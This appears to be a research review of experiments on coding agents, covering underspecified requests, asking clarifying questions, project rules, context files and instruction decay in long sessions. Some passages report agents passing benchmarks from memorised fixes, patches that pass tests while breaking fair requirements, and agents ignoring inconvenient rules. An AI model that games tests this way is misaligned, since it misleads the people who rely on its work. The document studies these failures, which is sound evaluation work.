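One explanation is that models have memorized the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them, from Django, require a parameter named `edit_only`. In its reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1 and decided to include it. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce details of some of the original fixes. A model that passes from memory meets an unstated requirement without inferring it from the request or the code.

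OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of longer tasks, then withdrew that advice after a second audit. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, frontier models' pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents and a researcher reviewed those and judged 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Human engineers reviewed them separately and judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken, but the true share could be higher because neither review covered the other 445 tasks.

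Most of the problems were overly strict tests, underspecified requests, misleading requests, or tests that checked too little. OpenAI counts a request as underspecified only if the hidden tests enforce a requirement that a reader could not reasonably infer. To judge this, it gave its investigating agents the project's code and a working environment, where they could read nearby files, run the tests and study how earlier attempts had failed. An ambiguity was reasonable if nearby code or the project's conventions resolved it, and the task was underspecified if nothing available to the model did. Several agents audited each task independently before the researcher made the final decision.

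The theatre example has one requirement of each kind. An agent can learn from the code that the project compares email addresses through `normalize_email`, but not that the first fifty people to sign up get free tickets.

The engineers started instead from the description, the tests and the reference solution, and five of them reviewed each task. Their categories overlapped with the agents' in 74% of cases, but they marked more tasks as broken. Reviewers who haven't explored the code may miss evidence that would settle a question, but those who have already seen the tests may find a requirement more obvious than they would have before. Having developers attempt the tasks without seeing the tests would be a better check of what people can infer, but neither review did this.

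The same benchmarks also accept patches that break fair requirements. *TestJack* describes an automated auditor that writes new tests for what a request states or implies, and keeps only those that the reference solution passes. A second agent then checks each test against the request. On SWE-bench Pro, 219 of the 751 patches that had passed the benchmark's tests (29.2%) failed this audit. Across five benchmarks, 34.4% of 4,487 such patches failed, with rates ranging from 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified to 53.6% on SWE-Marathon, a set of very long tasks.

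These figures depend heavily on which unstated requirements count. A lower-compute version of the auditor reused each new test on the other attempts at the same task. It rejected 63.6% of the test-passing attempts on three benchmarks, but the full audit agreed with only about half of those rejections. *TestJack* attributes the disagreement mainly to underspecified requests.

### When the project holds the answer

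A fairer experiment would remove only requirements that the agent can discover. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark that does this, TiGanEval, in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*. They first examined 100 real sessions between users and coding agents. In 56% of them, the first instruction omitted something the work turned out to need. Of the useful requirements that users added later, 52% could have been inferred from the project, and the rest probably couldn't.

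The main example is an online shop whose checkout keeps timing out. The owner asks for a module that retries failed payments. But the shop's logs show that a payment that times out has usually gone through, and only the confirmation was lost. An agent that adds retries without looking at the logs will charge customers twice.

TiGanEval has 40 software tasks and 24 research tasks, each with five requirements. Human reviewers checked that an agent could infer every requirement from the code, the records, or experiments it could run. The short instruction covers at most two of the five. Each model also attempts the tasks with a full instruction, a comparison that *DevIntent* lacks.

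With the full instruction, eight frontier models each completed between 60.9% and 82.8% of the tasks. With the short instruction, their success rates fell by 53 to 67 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol dropped from 64.1% to 10.9%, and MiMo-v2.6-Pro, which did best with the short instruction, dropped from 81.3% to 28.1%.

These drops look larger because a task counts as complete only if the agent meets all five requirements. With the short instruction, Kimi K3 met 68.8% of the individual requirements but completed only 21.9% of the tasks. The research tasks also lower the average. The frontier models kept 56–81% of the requirement score they achieved with full instructions on software tasks, but 30–66% on research tasks. Liu and colleagues suggest that breaking an unstated software requirement often produces a visible error, while a research requirement may appear only in the records.

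Liu and colleagues varied the agents' standing instructions. In one version, they told the agent to treat the user's request as a complete specification, and in another, to treat it as evidence and investigate the project. The second version raised the share of requirements met on the first submission by 15.7 to 34.1 percentage points, so these models can infer a good deal when told to investigate. Adding a separate planning phase did not raise the completion rate for any of the three models tested. The agents often stopped exploring too early and then carried out an incomplete plan.

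Liu and colleagues also examined 100 failed attempts. In 25, the agent replaced a documented rule with one of its own. In 21, it failed to fix a violation that its own check had displayed. In 11, it fixed the reported case but not the underlying rule. In 10, it followed the user's mistaken belief despite contrary records, and in 5 it never ran the decisive experiment. In most of the rest, the agent broke down, for example by repeating the same action until it ran out of budget. Small models accounted for over half of those breakdowns.

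These failures suggest neglect much more strongly than a failure to reverse `1234` does, because the agent had the relevant evidence or could have obtained it. Still, the reviewers established only that the evidence existed, not that a human engineer would find it in a reasonable time. Liu and colleagues also built the tasks around users with large gaps in their knowledge, so the drop in success doesn't measure how often everyday requests go wrong.

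Telling an agent about a symptom helps less than stating the rule. After a failed submission, a simulated user reported a consequence, such as a double charge, and the agent could try again. The frontier models fixed 45% of the reported problems on the next submission and another 15% on the one after. They left the other 40% unfixed after both tries, yet they met 84% of the requirements behind those problems when the full instruction stated them.

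### Whether asking helps

When the project doesn't contain the answer, an agent can ask the user. Haing and colleagues note that models rarely do this by default. Most experiments on clarification tell the agent to ask, so they measure how well it asks and uses the answers, not whether it would ask without being told to.

*ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) took 750 short programming problems and made three ambiguous versions of each by removing the goal, removing technical details, or replacing a precise term with a vague one. Eleven agents then questioned a simulated user that answered from a script. GPT5-Coder recovered 95.1% of the missing details. Aider-GPT5, which runs GPT-5 inside a code-editing tool, recovered 39.6%, and the older CodeLlama-70B recovered 38.5%.

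To measure how much clarification helps, Li, Wu and Chang had GPT-4o write code directly from the ambiguous requests and from clarified versions. It solved 8.94% of the ambiguous requests and 89.02% of the clarified ones. Its success rate was lowest, at 6.71%, for requests with vague terms. But reviewers had checked that the ambiguous requests couldn't be solved without making assumptions, so the drop mainly reflects how much information was missing and is only weak evidence of how well GPT-4o uses the clues it has.

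*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on larger jobs, using 100 tasks built from software projects on the freelance platform Upwork that had each paid at least $4,000. The agent receives an incomplete request and some project files, then questions a simulated client that knows the full requirements. Once the agent decides it has asked enough, it writes the software without further help. A task counts as passed only if the software passes every acceptance test. Of the nine models, GPT-6 Astra passed the most tasks (67%), followed by Claude Opus 5 (63%) and Claude Fable 5.1 (60%). GLM-5.3 Flash passed the fewest (39%).

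Li, Wang and colleagues compared this procedure, for two of the models, with asking no questions and with providing the complete requirements up front. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) made a similar comparison on 250 GitHub issues from SWE-bench Verified, after removing information such as error messages or expected behaviour. One model asked the questions, GPT-5 answered them from the original issue, and a separate agent wrote the patch.

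| Tasks and model asking the questions | No questions | With questions | Full information | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance projects, GPT-5.6 Luna | 6.0% | 49.0% | 75.0% | 62% |
| Freelance projects, GLM-5.3 Flash | 5.0% | 39.0% | 71.0% | 52% |
| GitHub issues, GPT-5 | 22.4% | 35.6% | 41.6% | 69% |
| GitHub issues, small model trained to ask | 22.4% | 36.8% | 41.6% | 75% |

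Asking questions helped in every case and closed between about half and three-quarters of the gap. However, the very low scores without questions on the freelance projects may be partly due to how the projects were tested. The acceptance tests start the software in a fixed way and expect particular inputs and outputs, and an agent may be able to learn some of those details only from the client. Part of the improvement may therefore come from learning arbitrary details, like the function name in the Pylint task, rather than from understanding the client better.

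Agents still miss some requirements because they stop asking questions too soon. In *SWE-Clar*, the models were told to clarify important details, but when they ended the conversation, only 34–54% of the initially hidden requirements had been fully disclosed on average. Agents also fail to meet some requirements even when they have the information they need. In a separate quiz, each model correctly answered questions about some requirements that its software failed to meet. These made up 6.1–7.8% of all the requirements tested.

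*ICAE-Bench* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) isolated this second problem. Six models built 480 software projects from vague requests and could ask up to 16 questions about each. They uncovered 44–74% of the hidden constraints. GPT-5.5 uncovered more constraints than Claude Opus 4.8 (73.7% against 69.6%), but its projects passed slightly fewer test cases (37.2% against 38.2%). On 50 of the smaller projects, Peng and colleagues added all the available answers to the vague request before the agent started. Four of the six models still did worse than with a single complete specification. An agent can therefore have the right answers and still do worse because it has to fit them together itself.

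### The cost of asking

Questions take up the user's time, and a long series of them can cost more than correcting a wrong guess. Li, Wu and Chang build this into a score that discounts information by how late in the conversation it arrives:

score = (1 / number of missing details) × Σ 1 / log₂(turn + 1)

Each detail the agent recovers adds 1 to the sum if it is recovered in the first turn, 0.63 in the second and 0.5 in the third. GPT5-Coder tended to put several questions in one message and recovered details after 1.5 turns on average. Qwen2.5-Coder often asked about one detail, waited for the reply and only then identified another gap. It needed 2.4 turns on average and recovered fewer details (64.3%). The formula counts turns, not questions, so it doesn't penalize an agent for asking many questions in one message.

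Asking the user more questions doesn't reliably produce better code. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that as the number of questions grew, success levelled off and users could answer a smaller share of them. Users can usually supply an error message or a version number, but not the internal state of a program.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues therefore trained a small model, CLARITI, to ask fewer and more useful questions. Its reward is the average of four scores:

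reward = ¼ × (non-redundancy + diversity + answerability + relevance)

The first score falls when a question asks for something already in the issue, and the second falls when questions repeat one another or would suit almost any issue. The third is the share of questions that the full issue answers. The fourth gives more weight to the kinds of information that best predicted success in an earlier experiment, especially error messages. Questions that do badly at one stage earn no reward from later stages, so the model can't make up for redundant questions with relevant ones.

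CLARITI asked the user 3.0 questions per issue on average, 41% fewer than GPT-5's 5.1. The coding agent solved 36.8% of the 250 issues with CLARITI's help and 35.6% with GPT-5's, a difference of only three issues. Errors were the subject of 26.4% of CLARITI's questions and 10.2% of GPT-5's. In one case where GPT-5 asked only questions the user could not answer, CLARITI asked nothing.

When Vijayvargiya and colleagues left answerability out of the reward, success fell to 24.4%, barely better than asking nothing. They conclude that unanswerable questions harm the coding agent by filling its context with useless text. Their other results make that less certain. Before reinforcement learning, the model scored slightly higher on answerability than the final version but reached only 24.2% success. It asked half as many questions, so asking too few is also a plausible cause of failure. Even for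 the final model, the full issue answered only about 37% of the questions.

The timing of questions also matters. Li, Wang and colleagues found that agents did worse when they could keep asking questions as they worked than when they finished asking before writing any code. GPT-5.6 Luna's pass rate fell from 49% to 26%, and GLM-5.3 Flash's from 39% to 13%. They suggest that new answers may conflict with assumptions already built into the code, and that the agent may lose track of which assumptions still hold. They tested only two models, neither among the strongest, so better agents might handle late answers well.

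The simulated users in the clarification experiments are more helpful than many real ones. They reply every time, and they draw on written requirements that already contain the answers. In *SWE-Clar*, a second AI agent checked each reply before the coding agent saw it. A real client may be slow to respond, may not have decided yet, or may be wrong. In the payment example, the shop's owner doesn't know that the timed-out payments went through, so an agent that asks whether a retry is safe could get a confident but mistaken yes. The agent would have to read the logs to learn that the payments had gone through.

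## Experiments that state the project's rules

If agents break a project's rules mainly because nobody told them the rules, writing the rules down should prevent most violations. Researchers have tested this by putting the rules either in the prompt for a single task or in context files, which the harness loads for every task. The results differ greatly between studies that measured whether the code passed its tests and studies that measured whether it followed the rules.

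### One web service, four levels of constraint

In *Constraint decay*, Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026) kept a program's required behaviour fixed and varied the rules about how to build it. In each task, an agent started from an empty folder and wrote the server for a website where people publish articles. The prompt contained an API contract, a formal description of the requests the server must accept and the replies it must give for 19 operations, such as logging in or posting a comment. The prompt also named one of eight web frameworks, which are libraries that handle a server's routine work.

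Dente and colleagues then added up to three structural constraints. The first was a four-layer architecture, with each layer in its own directory and depending only on the layer below. The second was a particular database, either SQLite or PostgreSQL. The third was an object-relational mapper (ORM), a library that lets programmers handle database rows as ordinary objects instead of writing queries in the database language SQL. Tasks range from level 0, with none of these constraints, to level 3, with all three. Each framework has ten valid combinations, for a total of 80 tasks, and each agent attempted its tasks three times.

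The same behavioural tests graded every server, sending 32 requests and checking 291 assertions about the replies. One assertion, for example, is that an article shows up as a favourite after a user marks it as one. Separate rule checkers scan the new code for the required layers, database and ORM. If a checker finds a violation, the run scores zero, however well the server does on the behavioural tests.

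The table gives the average share of assertions passed for three combinations of harness and model. OpenHands is a harness with many tools, and Mini-SWE-Agent is one that only runs shell commands. The last column gives the share of level 3 runs that passed every assertion and every rule check.

| Harness and model | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Fully correct at level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
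| OpenHands, MiniMax-M2.5 | 95.6% | 97.0% | 87.3% | 78.6% | 8.3% |
| Mini-SWE-Agent, GPT-5.2 | 78.2% | 49.3% | 27.1% | 48.0% | 25.0% |
| OpenHands, Qwen3-Coder-Next | 73.0% | 51.7% | 42.7% | 27.6% | 4.2% |

Eight combinations passed more than half of the assertions at level 0. Their losses between level 0 and level 3 ranged from 13.6 to 45.5 percentage points and averaged 30. Not every added requirement lowered scores. GPT-5.2 recovered 21 points when the ORM requirement was added, and Dente and colleagues suggest that naming the ORM clarified the intended way of handling data. But they ran this model on only 16 of the tasks, so each of its scores comes from 12 runs.

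The choice of framework mattered about as much as the constraints. Across three models in both harnesses, the average score was about 50% with Express, Koa and Flask, 25.4% with Django and 24.2% with FastAPI. Dente and colleagues point out that the first three are small and explicit, whereas Django and FastAPI rely heavily on conventions that a programmer has to know. Hono is also small but came last, at 18.5%, perhaps because it needs an adapter to run in the study's environment. The ranking also depends on the model. In Mini-SWE-Agent, Qwen3-Coder-Next scored 63.1% with FastAPI, while GPT-5-mini scored 21.4%.

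### Ignored rules or a harder task

The data in the "constraint decay" study suggest that agents' scores fall as rules pile up mainly because the code behaves wrongly, although the name implies that agents drop the rules. When Dente and colleagues turned off the rule checkers and counted only the behavioural tests, no score changed by more than 2.7 points, and the average loss was still 28 points. Of Qwen3-Coder-Next's 194 failed runs in Mini-SWE-Agent, only 1% were rule violations, while in about 71% the server started but behaved wrongly.

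Many of those errors involved the database. Of Qwen3-Coder-Next's 137 logic errors, 25.5% were queries that ran but returned the wrong data, and 21.2% were crashes from misusing the database or the ORM. Each kind made up 15% of MiniMax-M2.5's 20 logic errors, but half of the 20 came from one default in the Fastify framework, which rejects certain requests that have an empty body.

In pairs of tasks that differed in only one constraint, requiring PostgreSQL lowered the score by an average of 19.3 points, SQLite by 14.3, the layered architecture by 9.1 and the ORM by less than 2. A database requirement makes the program itself harder to write, because without it an agent could keep the articles in memory and would have no queries to get wrong. The models also read more text per run, averaging 1.0 million tokens at level 0 and 3.1 million at level 3. Most of the 30-point loss therefore reflects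 a harder task. The 9.1-point drop for the architecture is a better estimate of the effect of having to follow a rule that leaves the program's behaviour unchanged.

The checkers are lenient, so the study doesn't show that the agents followed the rules well, either. A Python program passes the check for SQLAlchemy, the required ORM, if its dependency list mentions the library, even if the code sends all its queries in plain SQL. The architecture checker examines directories and imports, so it would miss business logic in a file in the request-handling layer. A human reviewer might find many more violations.

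Dente and colleagues also removed features from five existing implementations of the same website and asked agents to restore them. The projects already used layers, PostgreSQL and an ORM, but the prompt didn't mention these constraints. GPT-5.2 restored 50% of the features in one harness and 55% in the other, and the other three models did worse. Dente and colleagues graded these 20 tasks only with behavioural tests, and they accept that they can't attribute the difficulty to the constraints alone.

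### Rules about order and priority

Developers also give agents rules about how to work, such as reproducing a bug before fixing it or reporting which commands they ran. Zhu, Lei and colleagues (*ANCHOR*, 2026) added such rules to 358 tasks from real GitHub issues in 23 projects. They first catalogued what developers require of agents in practice, then had a language model write suitable requirements for each task. The tasks have 2,836 individual requirements in total, about eight each.

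There are also 600 relations between requirements, of three types. An AND relation means the requirements must be met together, and a THEN relation means they must be met in a given order. A PRIORITY relation ranks conflicting requirements by importance. For example, a developer might want a fix confined to one file but care more about leaving the public interface unchanged. An agent that has to edit a second file to keep the interface unchanged still satisfies the relation.

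Simple programs checked what they could, such as the number of changed files, and a language model judged the rest from the patch and the record of the agent's actions. The best of 19 configurations, Claude Opus 4.8 in a harness called Cline, met 70.1% of the individual requirements and 63.7% of the relations, but it met every requirement and relation on only 19.0% of the tasks.

Adding the rules hardly affected whether agents solved the tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 45.3% of tasks without the rules and 43.6% with them. Across the 14 configurations in the main comparison, the solve rate rose by an average of 0.7 points. *Constraint decay* found steep losses instead. The results probably differ because most of ANCHOR's rules limit how an agent solves the same problem, whereas a required database adds something to build. Agents can also solve a task while ignoring an inconvenient rule, as Zhu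 and colleagues note, and still pass the tests.

The 19.0% is hard to interpret. If Claude Opus 4.8 missed requirements independently, it would meet all eight in an average task only about 6% of the time (0.70⁸). The higher actual figure suggests that its misses cluster in some tasks, although variation in the number of requirements may also contribute. Even a perfect agent might fall well short of 100%. Five engineers checked the requirements for 50 tasks and judged 94% feasible. If the infeasible ones are spread at random, only about 61% of tasks with eight requirements contain none. The strict score also penalizes an agent for giving up a lower-priority requirement, even when the PRIORITY relation allows it.

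Agents followed rules about the code itself more often than rules about how to work and what to report. In the main comparison, they met 66.6% of the requirements on the scope of a change and 65.7% of those on code style, but only 50.1% of those on workflow and 41.0% of those on reporting. On average, they satisfied 64.0% of the PRIORITY relations but only 46.7% of the THEN relations. Much of the shortfall was therefore in workflow and reporting, where a maintainer often can't see the failures in the finished patch.

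Zhu and colleagues also had a model label the causes of 20,726 failures. It attributed 38.2% to the agent not noticing the rule, 21.9% to the agent giving it too little priority and 5.2% to lack of ability. This resembles Sharma's distinction between overlooking a rule and overriding it. But the labels are guesses based on the text of the rule and the grader's explanation, and they can't show what the agent noticed. The comparison between harnesses is firmer evidence that lack of ability isn't the whole explanation. GPT-5.4-Mini met 58.5% of all requirements and relations in the OpenCode harness but 30.8% in Cline. The comparison doesn't show which part of the harness makes the difference.

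### Six database rules

A model can also try to follow a rule and still not enforce it properly. In *When the Application Layer Is Disposable*, Kalumin and Deshpande (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra to write SQL for a database of students, instructors and the material they contribute. The data had to follow six rules that the database itself didn't enforce. For example, an instructor could have at most five advisees, and no student could have the same email address as an instructor. For each rule, Kalumin and Deshpande chose one update that might break it. Each model wrote the SQL for that update five times without the rules in the prompt and five times with all six.

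None of the 60 responses written without the rules checked for a violation. With the rules stated, 55 of 60 contained some kind of check, four had none and one was empty. In 40 responses, the check was a condition attached to the update, as in this simplified example:

```sql
UPDATE student SET advisor_id = 17
WHERE person_id = 812
  AND (SELECT COUNT(*) FROM student WHERE advisor_id = 17) < 5;
```

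If instructor 17 already has five advisees, this statement changes nothing and reports no error. The rule holds, but whoever requested the change may believe that student 812 now has an advisor. Another 15 responses checked the rule and raised an error if the update would break it.

Either kind of check can fail when two people use the database at once. If instructor 17 has four advisees and two requests arrive together, each may count four and add a student, leaving the instructor with six. PostgreSQL's general solution is to use a strict mode, in which simultaneous changes have the same effect as changes made one at a time, and to retry any that the database rejects. Only one of the 60 responses did this. Some other responses locked tables or rows, which can prevent the problem but may delay other users or fail if other code doesn't use the same locks.

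Stating the rules clearly raised the share of responses with a check from 0% to 92%. But a stated rule can carry unstated requirements. "At most five advisees" doesn't specify, for example, what should happen when a request breaks the rule or whether the rule must hold under simultaneous requests. The study is small, and Kalumin and Deshpande identified the possible violations by reading the SQL, not by running it under load. They conclude that the database itself should enforce such rules, whoever writes the code.

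### Context files and test results

Many developers put a project's rules in a context file so they don't have to repeat them in every prompt. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), a census of these files, found that their rules most often concern code conventions, building the software and the agent's workflow. Of the projects, 49.7% have a rule about verifying work before declaring it done, and 48.2% have one about writing tests. Most files also describe the project.

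*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these context files help agents complete tasks. The projects in SWE-bench had no developer-written context files, so the researchers built CTXBENCH, a benchmark of 138 tasks from 12 less well-known Python projects that had them. Four agents attempted each task with no context file, with the developers' file, and with a file the agent had generated. The agents were Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2, Codex with GPT-5.1 mini, and Qwen Code with Qwen3-30B-Coder. They also attempted 300 SWE-bench tasks with and without generated files.

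Neither kind of file significantly changed the share of tasks that passed their tests. The developers' files raised it by an average of 2.4 percentage points on CTXBENCH (p = 0.21), so a small benefit remains possible. Generated files lowered it by 2 points there (p = 0.37) and by 0.5 points on SWE-bench (p = 0.87). The developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones (p = 0.038).

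Generated context files raised the agents' average cost by 20% on SWE-bench and 23% on CTXBENCH, and the developers' files raised it by about 19%. Agents given a context file ran more tests, searched more and read more files. GPT-5.1 mini also spent steps looking for the context file and rereading it, although the harness had already supplied the text. Descriptions of the project's layout, which many guides recommend, did not help agents reach the relevant code in fewer steps.

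*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) reports a similar result from a smaller experiment with newer models. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 attempted 15 tasks from three Python projects, and Codex with GPT-5.5 attempted the same 15 and two more. Each agent tried each of its tasks three times without context, three times with the whole context file in its prompt, and three times with reference pages it could open when needed, for a total of 288 graded runs.

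| Agent | No context | Whole file in the prompt | Reference pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 53.3% | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| Codex | 58.8% | 56.9% | 52.9% |

None of these differences is statistically significant, but the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. Khatri calculated that it would have detected a 30-point improvement only 57% of the time, and that reliably detecting a 10-point one would take 120 to 200 tasks. In two of the three projects, the reference pages contained 10 to 18 times as much text as the context file, so that comparison changes both what the agents could read and how they received it.

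Khatri reports that in attempts that failed only a few tests, the agents usually knew the relevant facts but made a mistake in the design or the details. One task required the program to renew a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that tried again after the token had been rejected. In another, the agent had read in the code which arguments the program should refuse, but it connected the check wrongly. A list of the project's conventions would not have prevented either mistake. When Khatri reran these two tasks, with three attempts for each agent and type of context, adding context never improved the results.

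*The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation* (Polandra, Higo and Kula, 2026) examined which contents of a context file matter most. It defined five categories: project overview, function descriptions, implementation details, testing instructions and steps for rebuilding the project. For each of five tiny Python libraries, a model wrote 31 context files, one for every possible combination of categories. The same model then had to rebuild the library from each file alone.

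GPT-5.4's versions compiled 98% of the time, but only 13% passed all of the original tests. None of the versions by Gemma 4, a smaller open model, passed them all. Files with rebuilding steps, the best category for GPT-5.4, led to a fully correct library 16.25% of the time, compared with 12.5% for files with testing instructions. Each group had 80 libraries and one attempt per file, so the difference was three libraries. Adding more categories did not reliably help.

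This task is also very different from ordinary maintenance, where the agent can read the code. The tests call the library's functions by name, so a model working from a context file that omits those names would have to guess them. The experiment shows that a context file is a poor substitute for source code, but it provides little evidence about whether the file helps an agent that can also read the code.

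### Context files and compliance

Gloaguen and colleagues found no clear improvement in success, but their agents did respond to the context files. Agents used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, an average of 1.6 times per task when the context file mentioned it and less than 0.01 times when it didn't. They used project-specific tools an average of 2.5 times per task when the file mentioned them and less than 0.05 times when it didn't. Part of the gap could arise because projects that mention a tool are the ones that use it, but agents also used these tools more with a context file than without one.

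*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) measured compliance more directly by using a rule that an agent would never follow by chance. The context file told Claude Code to begin every function it wrote or changed with the comment `// @tracked`, supposedly for an internal audit system. McMillan ran 1,650 sessions on two web projects, mostly with Sonnet 4.6. Without the context file, none of the 524 functions in the main comparison had the comment. With the file, 67.7% of functions had it.

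The effect is large, but about a third of the functions still broke a rule that was easy to understand and follow. McMillan tried to find out why by changing the file. Compliance stayed between 60% and 68% whether the file had 25 lines or 500, and whether the rule came at the top, middle or bottom. Adding a second file that contradicted the rule by prohibiting ordinary comments inside functions made no difference either (64.1% with the second file and 63.7% without).

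These results are evidence against the idea that agents miss rules because of where the rules appear in a file, at least for files of this length. However, the experiment can't rule out differences of less than about 6 points, and it didn't test repeating the rule. The task mattered much more. Compliance was 84.4% when the agent wrote a new button and 45.1% when it reworked an existing sidebar. The existing functions had no such comments, so the agent may have been copying the surrounding code. But this was the only task that mainly involved changing old code, so something else about it could explain the lower compliance. Compliance also tended to fall as the agent wrote more functions in a session.

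*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) studied rules that developers actually write, rather than artificial ones such as a comment at the top of a function. The researchers matched 621 versions of context files with 6,541 commits that agents made in 268 open-source projects. One language model extracted the instructions from the files, and another model wrote a short program to check each instruction. Agents followed the instructions more often than not, but the results split sharply between instructions they followed consistently and instructions they essentially never followed.

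Some of that split may come from the checking programs. Voria and colleagues accepted a program if it gave the right answers on at least two of ten invented examples and another program largely agreed with it, so a faulty program could make it look as if agents always ignored an instruction. The programs also can't check rules about how an agent works, because they examine only what it committed. Voria and colleagues also didn't compare the results with the same projects without a context file, so an agent that used a project's naming style might have been following the existing code rather than the file.

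Agents can miss rules that are written down in a project, and quoting a rule in the prompt improves compliance with only some rules. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested four agents on projects with policies about AI-generated contributions, such as a duty to disclose the use of AI. In 347 runs without a reminder, agents opened the relevant policy file only 12 times. When the prompt quoted the rule, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 disclosed its involvement 77% of the time, up from 37%. Compliance with rules that required verifying the work barely changed, whatever the prompt contained.

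### Why the results don't conflict

Passing tests and following rules are different outcomes, and the experiments on context files seem to disagree only if the two are treated as one. The next table shows them separately.

| Experiment | Outcome | Without the file or mention | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khatri, Claude Code | Runs that pass the tests | 53.3% | 55.6% |
| Khatri, Codex | Runs that pass the tests | 58.8% | 56.9% |
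| McMillan, Sonnet 4.6 | Functions with the required comment | 0% | 67.7% |
| Gloaguen and colleagues | Uses of uv per task | Under 0.01 | 1.6 |

For example, suppose an agent working on the theatre's mailing list always writes a correct `unique_emails` function but copies the comparison rule into it instead of calling `normalize_email`. The developers then add an instruction to call `normalize_email` to the context file, and the agent follows it. Compliance rises from 0% to 100%, but the pass rate stays at 100% because both versions pass the tests.

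CTXBENCH has this property by design. Gloaguen and colleagues asked a model to write tests that would accept any implementation that solved the task, and they revised tests that were too closely tied to the original solution. This makes the tests fair, but they usually can't detect a broken convention. The benchmark's task descriptions are also unusually complete, with sections on expected behaviour and precise specifications, which leaves less for a context file to add. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend using context files for unusual coding practices and leaving out general descriptions of the project.

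The two outcomes are still related. Across ANCHOR's 19 configurations, those that solved more tasks also tended to follow more rules (rank correlation 0.91). But a system can be better at one and worse at the other. *ProjDevBench* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had agents build 20 complete programs and scored the programs separately on tests and on a review of whether they followed the task's rules, such as a ban on certain libraries. In the Augment harness, GPT-5 scored higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the tests (72.1 against 66.1 out of 100) but lower in the review (73.3 against 86.3).

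The lack of a clear effect on success suggests that a typical context file won't make an agent much better at solving a well-described task, so a project needs another reason to pay for the extra text, such as keeping its code consistent. These experiments provide only indirect evidence that the files achieve this, because none of them compares how well finished patches follow a project's real conventions with and without its own context file.

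*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) also notes that an average effect near zero may mean that a file helps on some tasks and hurts on others. Khatri found one project where the file seemed to help with speed. The file included a warning that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes, and Claude Code ran the whole suite 2.4 times per attempt with the file in its prompt, compared with 3.7 times without it. Following a file can also do damage. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), Codex rewrote existing code to match a rules file in 20 of 80 runs, and the project's tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

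## Experiments on instructions given early in a long session

In McMillan's experiment, agents tended to follow the comment rule less often as they wrote more functions in a session. An instruction can stop working during a session in two ways: it can lose influence over what the model writes while still in the context window, or compaction can delete it. Suppose the theatre manager starts a session by telling the agent not to touch the sign-up form, and two hours later the agent edits the form. The patch looks the same in both cases, but the remedies differ. If the instruction is still in the context window, a reminder may restore its influence. If compaction deleted it, the harness can repeat it only if it kept a copy.

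### Instructions that lose influence

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) measured how well 12 models followed formatting rules as a conversation grew. Each model helped a simulated user investigate a failed web service. On the second turn, it read a policy file with eight rules. Three required every reply to include a "STATUS:" header, an incident number and a closing tag. The other five banned bullet points, headings, code blocks, the first person and the word "however". At a turn between 5 and 25, the user asked for a long report on the incident, and a program checked the report against the rules. The experiment had 4,416 runs, usually 30 for each combination of model, turn and set-up.

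Gamage recorded rule-by-rule results for only four of the models. The table gives the share of reports that followed a given rule in the simplest set-up.

| Model and rule | Turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 13 | Turn 16 | Turn 20 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3, no bullet points | 73% | 53% | 37% | 33% | 27% | 20% |
| Mistral Large 3, incident number | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
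| Qwen 3.5, no bullet points | 60% | 37% | 30% | 27% | 20% | 10% |
| Qwen 3.5, incident number | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Nemotron 120B, no bullet points | 77% | 43% | 43% | 60% | 50% | 63% |
| Nemotron 120B, incident number | 37% | 83% | 77% | 97% | 97% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 31B, no bullet points | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Only Gemma 4 31B followed the rules almost every time. It broke none in this set-up. In a harder one, the harness also offered 20 cloud-computing tools, whose descriptions added about 10,000 tokens, and Gemma used bullet points in two of 185 runs. With those tools, Qwen 3.5 followed the rule against bullet points in only 10% of reports by turn 5.

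For the other eight models, Gamage gives only the share of reports that broke at least one rule. In the simplest set-up, that share rose from 3% at turn 5 to 47% at turn 25 for Llama 3.3 70B and from 16% to 27% for Claude Sonnet 4. For GPT-4o, it was at least 87% at every depth, so it had little room to rise.

Gamage's data support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that prohibitions decay while instructions to do something persist. Most of the decline came from the ban on bullet points. Mistral's compliance with the ban on code blocks also fell, from 100% to 53%, but all four models followed the bans on the first person and "however" at least 90% of the time. Adding the closing tag was an instruction to do something, but Qwen 3.5 did it in fewer than half of its reports at every depth. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) found nearly the opposite pattern within single replies.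 When models also had a maths problem to solve, bans on commas and on certain words held up best, and instructions about how to end the reply had some of the largest drops in compliance, up to 50 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.1.

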